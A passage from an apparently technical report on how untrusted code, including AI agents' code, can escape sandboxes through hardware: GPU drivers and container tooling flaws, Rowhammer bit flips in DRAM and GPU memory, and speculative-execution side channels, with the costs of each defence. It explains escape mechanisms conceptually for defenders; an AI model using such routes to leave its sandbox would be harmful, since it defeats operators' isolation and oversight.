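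Mistakes in the tables are harder to notice. A driver may map more memory than its device needs. Some systems also delay cancelling old permissions because cancelling them after every transfer is slow. For a short time, the device can still reach memory that the kernel has already given to another task.

A GPU has its own memory, with page tables that the driver sets up, and the IOMMU doesn't check accesses that stay inside the card. On gVisor's mailing list, a user asked whether gVisor stops GPU programs from making arbitrary transfers on machines that have no IOMMU. Jamie Liu, a gVisor developer, answered that gVisor adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver configures (Liu and Ge, 2023). Without an IOMMU, the secrecy of all the host's memory therefore depends on the GPU and its driver, however strictly the sandbox restricts system calls.

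Device firmware should be trusted no more than the driver. A modern GPU contains small processors whose firmware helps control the card's memory and data transfers. gVisor's *Security Model* excludes attacks such as plugging in a storage device with a malicious file system. That exclusion is reasonable when sandboxed code can't access the hardware, but less so when the code can send work to a GPU, because a firmware flaw might let it use the device to attack the host.

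### Three ways to give a sandbox a GPU

AI workloads need GPUs to train models and run them at a useful speed. An operator can let several containers share a GPU, divide it in hardware, or give the whole device to a single virtual machine. Dividing it works differently for containers and virtual machines, so the table lists those two cases separately.

| Arrangement | Driver | Firmware | GPU memory |
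|---|---|---|---|
| Several containers share a GPU | One driver in the host's kernel serves them all | Shared | One pool, which the driver's page tables divide |
| Each container gets a hardware partition | One driver in the host's kernel serves them all | Shared | Separate portions of the same memory chips |
| Each virtual machine gets a share or partition | Each guest has its own, but a manager on the host serves them all | Shared | Divided by the manager, or by the hardware if it supports partitions |
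| One virtual machine gets the whole GPU | The guest's own | The next user inherits it | The next user inherits it, so someone must clear it |

#### Sharing between containers

Sharing a GPU is the cheapest arrangement and provides the weakest isolation. The simplest form is time-sharing, in which containers take turns on the GPU. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the guide to sandboxes on Google's container service, tells customers not to use time-sharing for sandboxed containers because it doesn't fully isolate them on the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run on the GPU at the same time. It keeps their memory separate but doesn't isolate errors, so a fault in one program can make another fail. gVisor's designers doubted that sandboxed containers could safely use this service.

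#### Dividing the GPU

NVIDIA offers Multi-Instance GPU on some of its data-centre GPUs, which splits the chip into up to seven partitions, each with its own computing units and share of the cache and memory. This is an improvement for containers that would otherwise compete for the same circuits, and it keeps errors in one partition from stopping the others. But the containers still send their requests to the same driver in the same kernel, so a driver flaw that gives one container kernel access also defeats the partitioning. The partitions also share memory chips, which can suffer bit flips.

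When virtual machines share a GPU, each runs a guest driver, and NVIDIA's vGPU manager coordinates them from the host. A flaw in a guest driver exposes one guest, but a flaw in the manager can expose the host. The most serious flaw in the September bulletin is in the manager, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists it at 9.9 out of 10. An earlier flaw threatened only availability, by letting a guest flood the host with interrupts, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*.

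Separate drivers can also share a flaw. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes a use after free that affected the ordinary Linux driver, the guest driver and the manager. In a forum post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a customer asks whether the fix is necessary on a network with no outside connection, given that the flaw needs local access. The question is reasonable only for servers that run nothing except trusted jobs.

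#### Giving away the whole device

Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains how Docker's sandboxes use VFIO, a Linux feature, to assign a graphics card directly to a virtual machine. The host detaches its own GPU driver, and the software in the sandbox operates the card. If that software exploits the guest's NVIDIA driver, it gains control of a guest kernel that the operator already distrusted.

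The host now depends on the IOMMU, VFIO and the hypervisor, which together contain much less code than a GPU driver. It also depends on the card's firmware, which is easy to overlook. A virtual machine that controls a whole card may be able to alter the card's state, and the change could remain after the virtual machine shuts down. An operator who reuses cards needs a reset that clears their memory and a way to check their firmware.

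The main drawback is that each Docker sandbox needs its own GPU, which nothing else can be using. Docker calls the feature experimental and supports it only on Linux machines with x86 processors.

Google Cloud doesn't offer this choice. Its microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start fast, don't support GPUs, so a customer who needs a GPU in a sandbox there has to use gVisor. The gVisor design document notes that Google passes GPUs through to the virtual machines it rents out. A driver flaw would then endanger everything in the customer's virtual machine, but the hypervisor would still separate that machine from Google's physical host.

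### The software that attaches GPUs to containers

A container needs device files and matching driver libraries to use a GPU, and on most systems the NVIDIA Container Toolkit puts them inside it. The toolkit isn't part of the kernel, but it runs with high privileges on the host and handles containers that may hold untrusted code. The GPU Operator is a package that manages the toolkit and drivers on clusters. According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, it needs high privileges because its components must access the host's files and devices, restart system services and load kernel modules.

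The toolkit therefore belongs in the trusted computing base of every GPU container it prepares, and it has needed repeated repairs:

| Published | Flaw | Possible effect | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | CVE-2024-0132 | Escape from the container and access to the host's files | 1.16.2 |
| February 2025 | CVE-2025-23359 | A crafted container image gains access to the host's files | 1.17.4 |
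| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23266 | Code runs with elevated permissions | 1.17.8 |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23267 | A crafted image alters data or stops the service | 1.17.8 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-24260 | Code execution, privilege escalation and altered data | 1.19.1 |

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) describes the 2024 flaw as a race condition. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* also describes the February 2025 flaw, which affected the default configuration, as a race condition. The two are related because the first fix was incomplete, and the security company Wiz worked with NVIDIA on the version that fixes both. The 2026 flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) scores at 8.5, is another race condition. Three such flaws in two years suggest that the individual fixes have not removed the underlying cause.

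An operator had to install six updates between autumn 2024 and July 2026 to stay protected against all the flaws on NVIDIA's list, including the less serious ones. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's July 2025 advice to switch off one optional start-up step until the update was installed. For the 2026 flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards.

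An attacker can exploit several of the flaws in the table through a crafted image. Operators who run agents only in images they built themselves are much less exposed to these flaws than operators who let an agent fetch or build its own.

NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. NVIDIA (2026) says that OpenShell can expose a GPU "without relaxing any other isolation layer", meaning that the agent remains an ordinary user with the same limits on files and network connections. The host's kernel enforces the limits on files, and the GPU driver is part of that kernel, so adding the GPU makes those limits depend on more code, even if the settings stay the same. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw, including a sandbox escape rated 9.9, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

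### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to leave the device out of the sandbox. An agent's model usually runs on someone else's servers or in a separate process, and most of the code the agent writes (tests, scripts, web pages) doesn't need a GPU. When code does need one, the operator can often put the GPU behind a service that accepts only a few kinds of job, so the sandbox never gets the device file. An attacker can then target that service, however, and it won't suit an agent whose task is to write new GPU code. A coding sandbox can almost always do without sound cards, cameras and USB ports too.

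#### Moving drivers out of the kernel

A driver can also run as an ordinary process. The research operating system MINIX 3 runs all its drivers this way and can restart one that crashes. A memory error in such a driver damages only its own process. However, the extra switches between processes take time, and adopting this design elsewhere would mean rewriting a very large body of existing code. The design also needs a working IOMMU, because without one a driver could program its device to overwrite kernel memory. Passing a whole GPU to a virtual machine provides much of the same separation and works with the manufacturer's existing driver.

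#### Filtering requests to the GPU driver

gVisor does what a general system-call filter can't. When a sandboxed program sends a control request to the GPU, gVisor copies the parameters into its own memory and then issues a request of its own to the real driver. Its developers have to write code for each type of request, so any type that they haven't implemented goes no further. The code described in pkg.go.dev's *nvproxy* keeps track of the supported requests for each driver version.

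This takes continual work, because NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the interface the same from one version to the next. Customers therefore get limited compatibility. Google Cloud supports only programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, and only on certain GPU models. For each release of its container service, it supports only the newest driver and the default one.

It is unclear how much security this adds. According to the 2023 design document, NVIDIA published too little about its vulnerabilities for gVisor's developers to work out how many the filtering would stop. Permitted requests still reach the real driver, and Google Cloud acknowledges that gVisor doesn't protect against all of the driver's flaws. If an attacker takes over gVisor, the only filter left is the general one, which can't read the parameters. Even so, a GPU container in gVisor is protected against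 flaws in the rest of the Linux kernel, unlike an ordinary GPU container.

#### Blocking known bad drivers on Windows

Windows normally loads a kernel driver only if it has a valid signature. The signature shows where the driver came from, but a genuine driver can still have a serious flaw. Attackers who already have administrator rights sometimes install an old signed driver and exploit its flaw to get into the kernel. Microsoft maintains a blocklist of these drivers, and Windows 11 has enforced it by default since 2022.

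The list can only cover drivers that Microsoft knows about, and Microsoft has to weigh each entry against the disruption to customers whose hardware or software would stop working. For a sandbox, the list is a second line of defence. Untrusted software that runs without administrator rights can't install a driver, but it can still send requests to any flawed driver that the owner has installed and left open to ordinary users.

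## Rowhammer: bit flips caused by memory access

Every protection described so far depends on memory cells keeping the values the processor last wrote to them. On many machines, a program can break that assumption just by reading its own memory. If it makes a memory chip open the same row of cells often enough in a short time, bits can change in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program or to the kernel. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

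Anderson judged in 1972 that hardware failure has little effect on security, based on experience with accidental faults, but Rowhammer is a hardware fault that a program can cause deliberately.

### How a bit flips

Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor acts as a switch that controls access to the capacitor. A charged capacitor means 1 in some cells and 0 in others. The cells form a grid, and the cells in each row share one control wire, the wordline.

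To read any part of a row, the chip raises the voltage on that row's wordline. This turns on the row's transistors, letting the charge flow to a set of amplifiers. The amplifiers detect each bit and immediately write it back. Engineers call this activating the row. Rows that share a set of amplifiers form a bank, and only one row in a bank can be active at a time.

Charge also leaks out of cells that no program is using. The memory controller, which is usually part of the processor, therefore refreshes every row on a schedule. During a refresh, as in an activation, the amplifiers read the bits before they fade and restore the full charge. In DDR3, the standard PC memory of the early 2010s, the controller refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds.

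Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that this refresh schedule is not always fast enough. Each time the voltage on a wordline rises and falls, it slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes some of their cells leak faster. One activation does no harm, but if a row is activated very many times between two refreshes of its neighbour, a susceptible cell in the neighbour may lose so much charge that the amplifiers read the opposite value. The next refresh then writes that wrong value back at full strength, so the error stays until a program overwrites it.

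In a control test, Kim and colleagues read a row many times while keeping it open, and no bits flipped. They concluded that repeatedly switching the wordline causes the bit flips. Researchers have since found that a row can also disturb its neighbours by staying open for a long time, an effect that *PuDHammer* (2025) calls RowPress.

Nobody has fully explained the leakage. The 2014 team suggested three mechanisms: electrical coupling that partly turns on the neighbouring row's transistors, unintended conducting bridges between components, and energetic electrons that get into neighbouring rows. At least one large manufacturer confirmed these as possible causes. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025), Luo, Yüksel and colleagues tested 96 real DDR4 chips under the conditions used in published device simulations, and the results did not match the simulations. They suspect that either the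 simulations miss an important mechanism or the usual methods for working out a chip's internal layout fail on modern chips. A longer study, *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), also found inconsistencies. Designers therefore can't yet calculate from theory how much protection a future chip will need, and have to measure it.

### How many activations it takes

A bank needs a minimum time between activations. For the fastest modules in the 2014 study it was 46.25 nanoseconds, which gives an upper limit for one refresh interval:

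64 ms ÷ 46.25 ns ≈ 1.4 million activations

The team's test equipment activated a row every 55 nanoseconds and lost some time to refresh commands, so its maximum was 1.14 million activations. In the weakest of three modules that the team examined closely, the first bit flipped after about 139,000 activations, which is 12% of the maximum and takes 7.6 milliseconds. This is consistent with a separate measurement, in which errors in that type of module disappeared only when the team refreshed each row at least every 8.2 milliseconds.

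Of the 129 modules, 110 had cells that flipped, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The earliest vulnerable module dated from 2010. Manufacturers had known about disturbance between cells since the first commercial DRAM chip and screened for it, but Rowhammer errors are hard to find in a factory. They mostly don't occur in the leakiest cells, which manufacturers already look for. In one module, only 700 of roughly a million leaky cells were also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Kim and colleagues estimated that searching a module exhaustively for vulnerable cells could take several days or more.

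Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting RowHammer*, repeated the exercise on 1,580 chips with every protection they could disable switched off. (The first author is a different Kim, who had also worked on the 2014 paper.) The table gives the threshold of the weakest chip in each group:

| Type of memory | Older chips | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 69,200 | 22,400 |
| DDR4 | 17,500 | 10,000 |
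| LPDDR4, a low-power type | 16,800 | 4,800 |

Within the table, the threshold falls from 69,200 to 4,800, a factor of 14. People often compare the 4,800 with the 139,000 from 2014, which is misleading because the 2020 figures count activations of each of two rows. The weakest chip therefore needed 9,600 activations in all.

These figures are worst cases. The weakest of the newer DDR4 chips from another manufacturer withstood 40,000, and many DDR3 chips showed no flips. But the LPDDR4 chips had built-in error correction that the team couldn't disable, so their cells may start to fail earlier than the table shows.

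The trend exists because manufacturers increase capacity by making cells smaller and packing them closer together. Smaller cells hold less charge, so a smaller loss can flip a bit, and closer cells disturb each other more. At 60 nanoseconds per activation, 9,600 activations take less than 0.6 milliseconds. If the controller refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds, more than fifty times that many activations fit between refreshes.

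### Why one bit matters

A program that causes a flip accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so the memory management unit does not block the accesses. They also involve no system calls that a filter could block. The flip occurs in a neighbouring row of memory, which can hold another program's pages.

Most flips would do little. A flip in a photograph changes a pixel, and one in running code may crash a program. A flip in a page table is far more serious, because the memory management unit uses the altered entry and no software checks it. If a permission bit flips, a read-only page may become writable. If a bit of the physical address flips, one of the program's addresses maps to a different page, possibly one that belongs to the kernel. A flip in the kernel's record of a user's identity could also give a program extra rights.

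The 2014 paper predicted that someone could turn such errors into an attack but did not develop one. In March 2015, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published the first privilege escalation based on Rowhammer, on the blog of Project Zero, Google's security research team. A flipped bit gave an ordinary Linux program write access to its own page table, which let it read and write all of the machine's physical memory.

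They also escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that inspected a program's code before running it and rejected unsafe instructions. The inspection worked correctly, but the attack then flipped a bit in the approved code and made it unsafe. Google changed the inspection to reject an instruction the attack relied on. Linux could not do the same, because processors of the time gave the kernel no way to stop ordinary programs from using that instruction.

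Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They had used whatever machines were at hand and warned that the sample was not representative. They also warned that a machine that showed no flips might show them in a longer or better test.

Virtual machines face the same problem, because the hypervisor's page tables and every guest's data are in the same memory chips. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) concluded in *RowHammer* that operating systems and hypervisors cannot guarantee isolation by themselves if the memory is unreliable.

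### Defences and what became of them

#### Faster refresh

Refreshing memory more often leaves less time for cells to leak and for activations to accumulate. In the 2014 tests, a refresh about every 8 milliseconds eliminated the errors in every module. But refreshes already took up 1.4% to 4.5% of a module's time, and refreshing that often would have raised this to 11% to 35%.

Manufacturers may have chosen a compromise that slows the attack without preventing it. Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit on one laptop in under five minutes. After they installed the latest firmware, which they suspected had raised the refresh rate, it took almost 40 minutes.

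By 2020 the thresholds had fallen too far for this defence to work alone. Kim and colleagues calculated that it is impractical for chips whose bits flip after fewer than 32,000 activations per row, because the controller would spend too much of its time refreshing.

#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits alongside the data, which requires 12.5% more memory chips in server modules. The most common kind corrects one wrong bit in each 64-bit word and detects two. If three or more bits are wrong, the errors can go unnoticed, or the correction can change a bit that was right.

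Kim and colleagues counted the errors per word in their worst module in 2014:

| Wrong bits in the word | Number of words | What standard ECC would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,709,721 | Correct the error |
| 2 | 181,856 | Detect it but not correct it |
| 3 or 4 | 2,266 | Possibly miss it |

ECC would have repaired 98% of the affected words, but an attacker can keep trying until one of the other words fails. The 2020 measurements also suggest that the gain is limited, since correcting one bit per word raised the threshold by at most a factor of 2.78 in DDR4.

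Many newer memory chips have built-in ECC. According to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), researchers at ETH Zürich proved that this on-die ECC does not stop Rowhammer in DDR5, the current generation of PC and server memory. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that engineers designed these codes for random faults, not for an attacker who chooses where to cause them.

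ECC is still worth having. The machine logs corrected errors, so a sudden increase can warn an administrator. A detected double error usually stops the program or the machine, and a crash is generally better than a silently altered page table. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the service can cause those crashes deliberately.

#### Targeted row refresh

It costs less to refresh only the rows in danger. The 2014 paper proposed doing this at random. Each time the controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during *N* activations is

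(1 − *p*/2)^*N*

With *p* at 0.001 and *N* at 100,000, this chance is about 2 in 10^22, and the extra refreshes slowed programs by only 0.2% on average. But the chance rises steeply as *N* falls. For the 9,600 activations that the weakest chip needed in 2020, the same *p* gives a chance of about 1 in 120, and an attacker could try many times a second. Designers can restore the protection by raising *p*, but this slows programs further. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the slowdown was 8% for a threshold of 4,800 activations and would reach 80% if thresholds fell to 128.

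Manufacturers instead built in targeted row refresh (TRR), which is meant to detect rows with many activations and refresh their neighbours. Each manufacturer keeps its version secret. TRR can track only a limited number of rows at once, and researchers have repeatedly caused bit flips in DDR4 memory despite TRR.

DDR5 brought better versions of these defenses. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zürich and Google, worked out how some of them operate. The team found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4 but still got past the defenses. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* (September 2025) reports that bits flipped in all 15 modules tested and that the fastest attack gained root in 109 seconds. Google calls it the first Rowhammer privilege escalation on an ordinary desktop computer with DDR5.

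All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and the attack ran on recent AMD processors. SK Hynix is the largest DRAM maker, so the result covers a lot of memory, but it doesn't give a failure rate for DDR5 in general, because other manufacturers have their own versions of TRR, which might be stronger or weaker.

The researchers recommended tripling the refresh rate, which stopped the attack but slowed the test system by 8.4%. Faster refresh is therefore still useful as a stopgap against a known attack. TechRadar's *New Phoenix RowHammer attack cracks open DDR5 memory defenses in minutes* points out that owners can't patch the chips, so modules already in use will remain vulnerable for years.

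#### Counting every activation

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter. When a count gets too high, the chip alerts the memory controller, which allows time for extra refreshes. Counting every row removes the weakness of TRR. In 2014, Kim and colleagues considered a counter for each row too expensive because a computer has millions of rows.

Google helped to define PRAC through JEDEC, the industry's standards body, which has approved it for future DDR5 and LPDDR6 memory. Before the Phoenix paper was presented in May 2026, Google wrote that existing DDR5 systems did not support PRAC. Because the label "DDR5" doesn't guarantee support, buyers need to check that both the memory and the processor have it.

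PRAC has a much sounder design than TRR, but TRR's weaknesses became clear only after researchers analysed it in real chips, and PRAC needs the same scrutiny. Its designers also have to set the alarm threshold low enough for the weakest cell and allow for RowPress, which depends on how long a row stays open. Even with counting, the extra refreshes take time. When Kim and colleagues simulated an ideal defence that refreshed a row only just before it would fail, it still slowed programs significantly at very low thresholds.

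#### Keeping neighbours apart

Software can also arrange memory so that rows belonging to different users are never close together. A flip then damages only the data of the user who caused it. Some designs leave empty rows as a barrier, and others give each user a separate region of the chips. These barriers must be wider as cells shrink. Kim and colleagues found flips as far as six rows from the intended victim in the newest LPDDR4 chips, compared with two in DDR3 and DDR4. The operating system or hypervisor also needs the chip's internal row layout, which manufacturers often don't disclose.

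### Graphics memory

GPUs have their own DRAM. Workstation cards usually use GDDR, while the largest data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. In *GPUHammer*, they flipped eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000. They saw no flips on an RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, which uses HBM. They could not tell whether those cards resisted the effect or whether a different test would have flipped bits.

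Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a neural network. The team stored five image-recognition models as 16-bit numbers, each with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction. The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, making its contribution far larger than the other values the network adds to it.

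One such flip reduced the five models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, roughly what random guessing among a thousand categories would achieve. The best model started at 80% and also fell below 0.1%. These are the lowest accuracies from 50 attempts per model, but an average of eight attempts was enough to remove 99% of a model's accuracy. Two other flips changed the fraction and made almost no difference.

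In this attack, two users take turns on the same GPU, and one damages the other's model without having to leave the sandbox or reach the host. The experiment assumed that ECC was off, which is the default on many of these cards because ECC uses about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning work with ECC on, and concluded that it would stop their attack with reasonable overhead. NVIDIA also recommends ECC as the main defence.

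#### The 2026 follow-ups

Later GPU attacks did reach the host. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. All three altered the GPU's page tables and gained control of the whole system. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU to be off, but GPUBreach succeeded with it on. The IOMMU is therefore worth enabling, but it can't be the only protection between a GPU and the host.

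ECC still stopped all of these attacks because they caused so few flips. *GPUThor*, which the University of Toronto group published in September 2026, reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as in 2025. With so many flips, some inevitably fall close enough together to defeat ECC's correction.

The group then enabled ECC on an A6000. An uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour, and each one left the GPU unusable until it was reset. The group also achieved privilege escalation with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. It had told NVIDIA in April and delayed publication until 25 August, when NVIDIA planned to issue a security notice.

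Turning on ECC, as NVIDIA advises, is still a sound first step because ECC corrects most flips and makes an attack much slower. But ECC is no longer enough to justify letting strangers share one of these cards. The results apply to GDDR6 workstation cards, and *GPUThor* did not test the HBM GPUs used for most large-scale AI training.

Dividing a GPU in hardware splits its memory so that two users' data never share a bank. Lin and colleagues expected this, or giving each user a whole GPU, to prevent one user from damaging another's model, but they had not tested either arrangement. Neither one obviously stops a program from attacking the page tables of the GPU it is using, which is how the later studies reached the host.

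Operators should also check who controls the ECC setting. Some cloud providers let a customer's virtual machine turn ECC off, and the Toronto group rented three of its cards from a provider that offered no way to turn it on.

### Is Rowhammer only a laboratory effect?

Researchers produced every result above on machines they owned or rented for testing. By comparison, the first reports of attacks using Copy Fail appeared within about a day of its disclosure. An attacker who can get a working kernel exploit for around $1,280 has little reason to develop a Rowhammer attack. The kernel exploit works on every machine with the same kernel, while a Rowhammer attack has to suit the particular memory and processor. Google also says that current defences make attacks harder and that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target's memory system.

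Several conditions have to hold at once:

- The attacker can run code on the machine, usually as an ordinary program, although researchers have also caused flips from JavaScript in a web page.
- The memory has cells that flip despite its built-in defences.
- Something valuable, such as a page table, occupies one of those cells.
- The attacker has enough time, and other work on the machine doesn't interfere. Seaborn and Dullien tested their attack on a lightly loaded computer and expected that a busy one, or a program inside a stricter sandbox, might require more work.

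An agent's sandbox meets the first condition by design, and an agent that runs for days may meet the last. The other two depend on the hardware and on chance, but an attacker can improve the odds by testing for vulnerable cells, because most of them flip repeatedly. In the 2014 experiments, more than 70% of them flipped in all ten trials.

A lack of reported attacks would also be weak evidence of safety. Memory without ECC keeps no record of a flip, and a machine that crashes after a failed attempt looks like one with a faulty module. Seaborn and Dullien could detect heavy hammering by checking the processor's performance counters for unusual bursts of memory access. They did not know how often this would raise false alarms, or how a system should respond to a real attack.

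A stronger reason for concern is that vulnerable memory stays vulnerable until someone replaces it, whereas an administrator can fix a kernel flaw with an update. Hardware also becomes a more attractive target as operators put better software barriers around untrusted code. Today a kernel flaw is the more likely way out of most sandboxes, so an operator who is months behind on updates should install them before addressing Rowhammer.

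Beyond that, how much to spend depends mainly on who shares the memory:

| System | What a flip could expose | Reasonable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud server that runs code from many customers | Other customers' data and the host | ECC, separate memory regions for each customer, tests of the actual modules, and faster refresh if they fail |
| GPU that different users share | Other users' models, and possibly the host | ECC, the IOMMU, and a whole GPU for each user |
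| One owner's computer that runs agents and also stores important keys | The keys | Moving the keys or the agents to another machine, with ECC if neither can move |
| Separate machine with one agent and nothing else of value | Little that the agent can't already reach | No special memory |
| Computer that runs only trusted programs | Nothing, unless untrusted code gets in | No special memory |

Google considers protection against Rowhammer necessary for secure isolation between cloud customers, and a cloud provider can spread the cost of testing over thousands of identical servers. A small operator can't realistically test memory modules against the latest attacks. Keeping untrusted code and valuable data on different machines is usually cheaper for that operator, and it also protects against attacks that nobody has published yet.

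## Processor side channels and hardware-encrypted memory

Rowhammer lets a program change data it has no right to touch. Processors have a different weakness that lets a program learn data it has no right to read, even when every permission check works correctly. The data leaks through side channels, which are physical or timing effects that depend on the data a computation uses. Lampson's borrowed program deliberately slowed the computer down to send a signal, but in a side-channel attack, the software that leaks the secret usually does so unintentionally.

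### How a correct check can still leak

A processor can execute hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A program can detect whether data came from a cache by timing its own reads.

Processors also save time through speculative execution. When the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready, the processor predicts which way the program will go, based on which way it went before, and starts executing that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and the program continues as if the extra work had never happened. But the discarded work leaves traces, as Gordon (2026) explains in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. In particular, any data it fetched stays in the cache.

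If that work used a secret to decide what to fetch, the contents of the cache now depend on the secret, and another program may be able to infer the secret by timing memory accesses. In the password-file example, the kernel and the memory management unit would both correctly deny the script access, but the file's contents could still leak.

### The flaws of 2018

Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) attributes it to processors that did not enforce the permission bit on kernel pages while executing instructions out of order. The processor raised a page fault only after the forbidden value had left a trace. Kernels at the time mapped their own memory into every program's page tables for speed, and many also mapped all physical memory there, so a program could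 eventually read almost all of it.

Spectre, disclosed at the same time as Meltdown, misleads the processor's predictor. One program influences the processor's predictions for another, and the second program's code briefly runs along a path it would not normally take. The second program is allowed to read its own secrets, so there is no late permission check to repair. This is why Spectre affects chips from many manufacturers and has been much harder to eliminate than Meltdown.

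Foreshadow followed in August 2018 and affected Intel processors. One version let a virtual machine read data belonging to the host or other guests. Another could read data from SGX enclaves, regions of memory that Intel's hardware is supposed to protect even from the kernel.

Intel then built defences against Meltdown and Foreshadow into new chips. *Fallout* (2019) examined whether owners of those chips could safely turn off the software fixes, and described a separate leak that let programs read data the kernel had written. Researchers have continued to find related leaks after each repair.

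### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zürich disclosed in 2025, matters most for sandboxes because a guest can use it to attack its host. Processors already kept a guest from influencing predictions in the host's kernel, but they did not fully protect the part of a hypervisor that can run as an ordinary program on the host. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the researchers read the memory of QEMU, a widely used program of this kind, and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes.

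SecurityWeek lists all AMD Zen processors and older Intel processors as affected. The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* also lists Intel's Alder Lake and newer generations, and chips from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. Administrators shouldn't rely on the shorter list, especially since the Linux kernel reports whether each machine is vulnerable and which fix is active.

Three disclosures from August and September 2026 describe leaks from the kernel to an ordinary program. The table gives the measured rates of these leaks and of VMScape, and the time each would take to read a 32-byte encryption key if the attacker already knew its location.

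| Disclosure | Boundary | Processor in the test | Bytes per second | Time for a 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | Guest to host | AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 1 second |
| Spectre on RISC-V | Program to kernel | T-Head Xuantie C910 | 338 | 0.1 seconds |
| Interrupt injection | Program to kernel | AMD | About 5 | About 6 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse | Program to kernel | Intel | 8 | 4 seconds |

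RISC-V is an open standard for processor designs. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that two families of these chips are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. Software defences written for Intel, AMD and Arm can't be used directly on RISC-V, so an unusual processor may be less protected than a common one.

Defences that clean the predictor before the processor uses it always leave a short gap between the cleaning and the use. In interrupt injection, an interrupt during that gap can contaminate the predictor again. Gordon reports that Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT caused wrong predictions on Intel and AMD chips. On an AMD machine with a current Linux kernel, they copied the file of hashed passwords in half their attempts. The script in the password-file example could therefore get the contents of the file without permission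 to open it.

Trujillo and Yan suggest cleaning the predictor again when the interrupt ends. This looks workable on AMD chips but could make the attack more reliable on Intel chips, although newer ones have an instruction that seems to help. Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow the machine too much.

Branch Target Reuse affects software that compiles code while it runs, including part of the Linux kernel. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reports that the processor makers acknowledged the problem but said software should fix it with the controls they already provide. Linux and Oracle have done so.

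Leaks can also cross between customers without involving the kernel. Cloudflare runs many of its customers' small programs, called Workers, inside a single process, where a language runtime has to keep them apart because page tables can't. Jungco (2026), in *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT*, reports that researchers leaked a login token from one Worker to another, and that Cloudflare says it has since mitigated the technique. Some sandboxes withhold accurate clocks to make timing harder to measure. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) is about cloud leaks that rely on remote timers, which restricting local clocks does not remove.

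### The defences and what they cost

#### Separate kernel page tables

The main software fix for Meltdown removes nearly all kernel memory from the page tables a program uses. When the processor executes instructions ahead of time, it has no valid address from which to fetch the kernel's data. The original paper, *Meltdown* (2018), confirmed that this stopped the leak except from a few locations that have to stay mapped.

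The processor now has to switch page tables when entering and leaving the kernel, as *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains. It may also have to discard its stored address translations, which slows the next few memory accesses. The delay is hardly noticeable in software that spends its time calculating, but it affects every system call, and a database or build tool makes a great many of them.

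#### Clearing predictors and buffers

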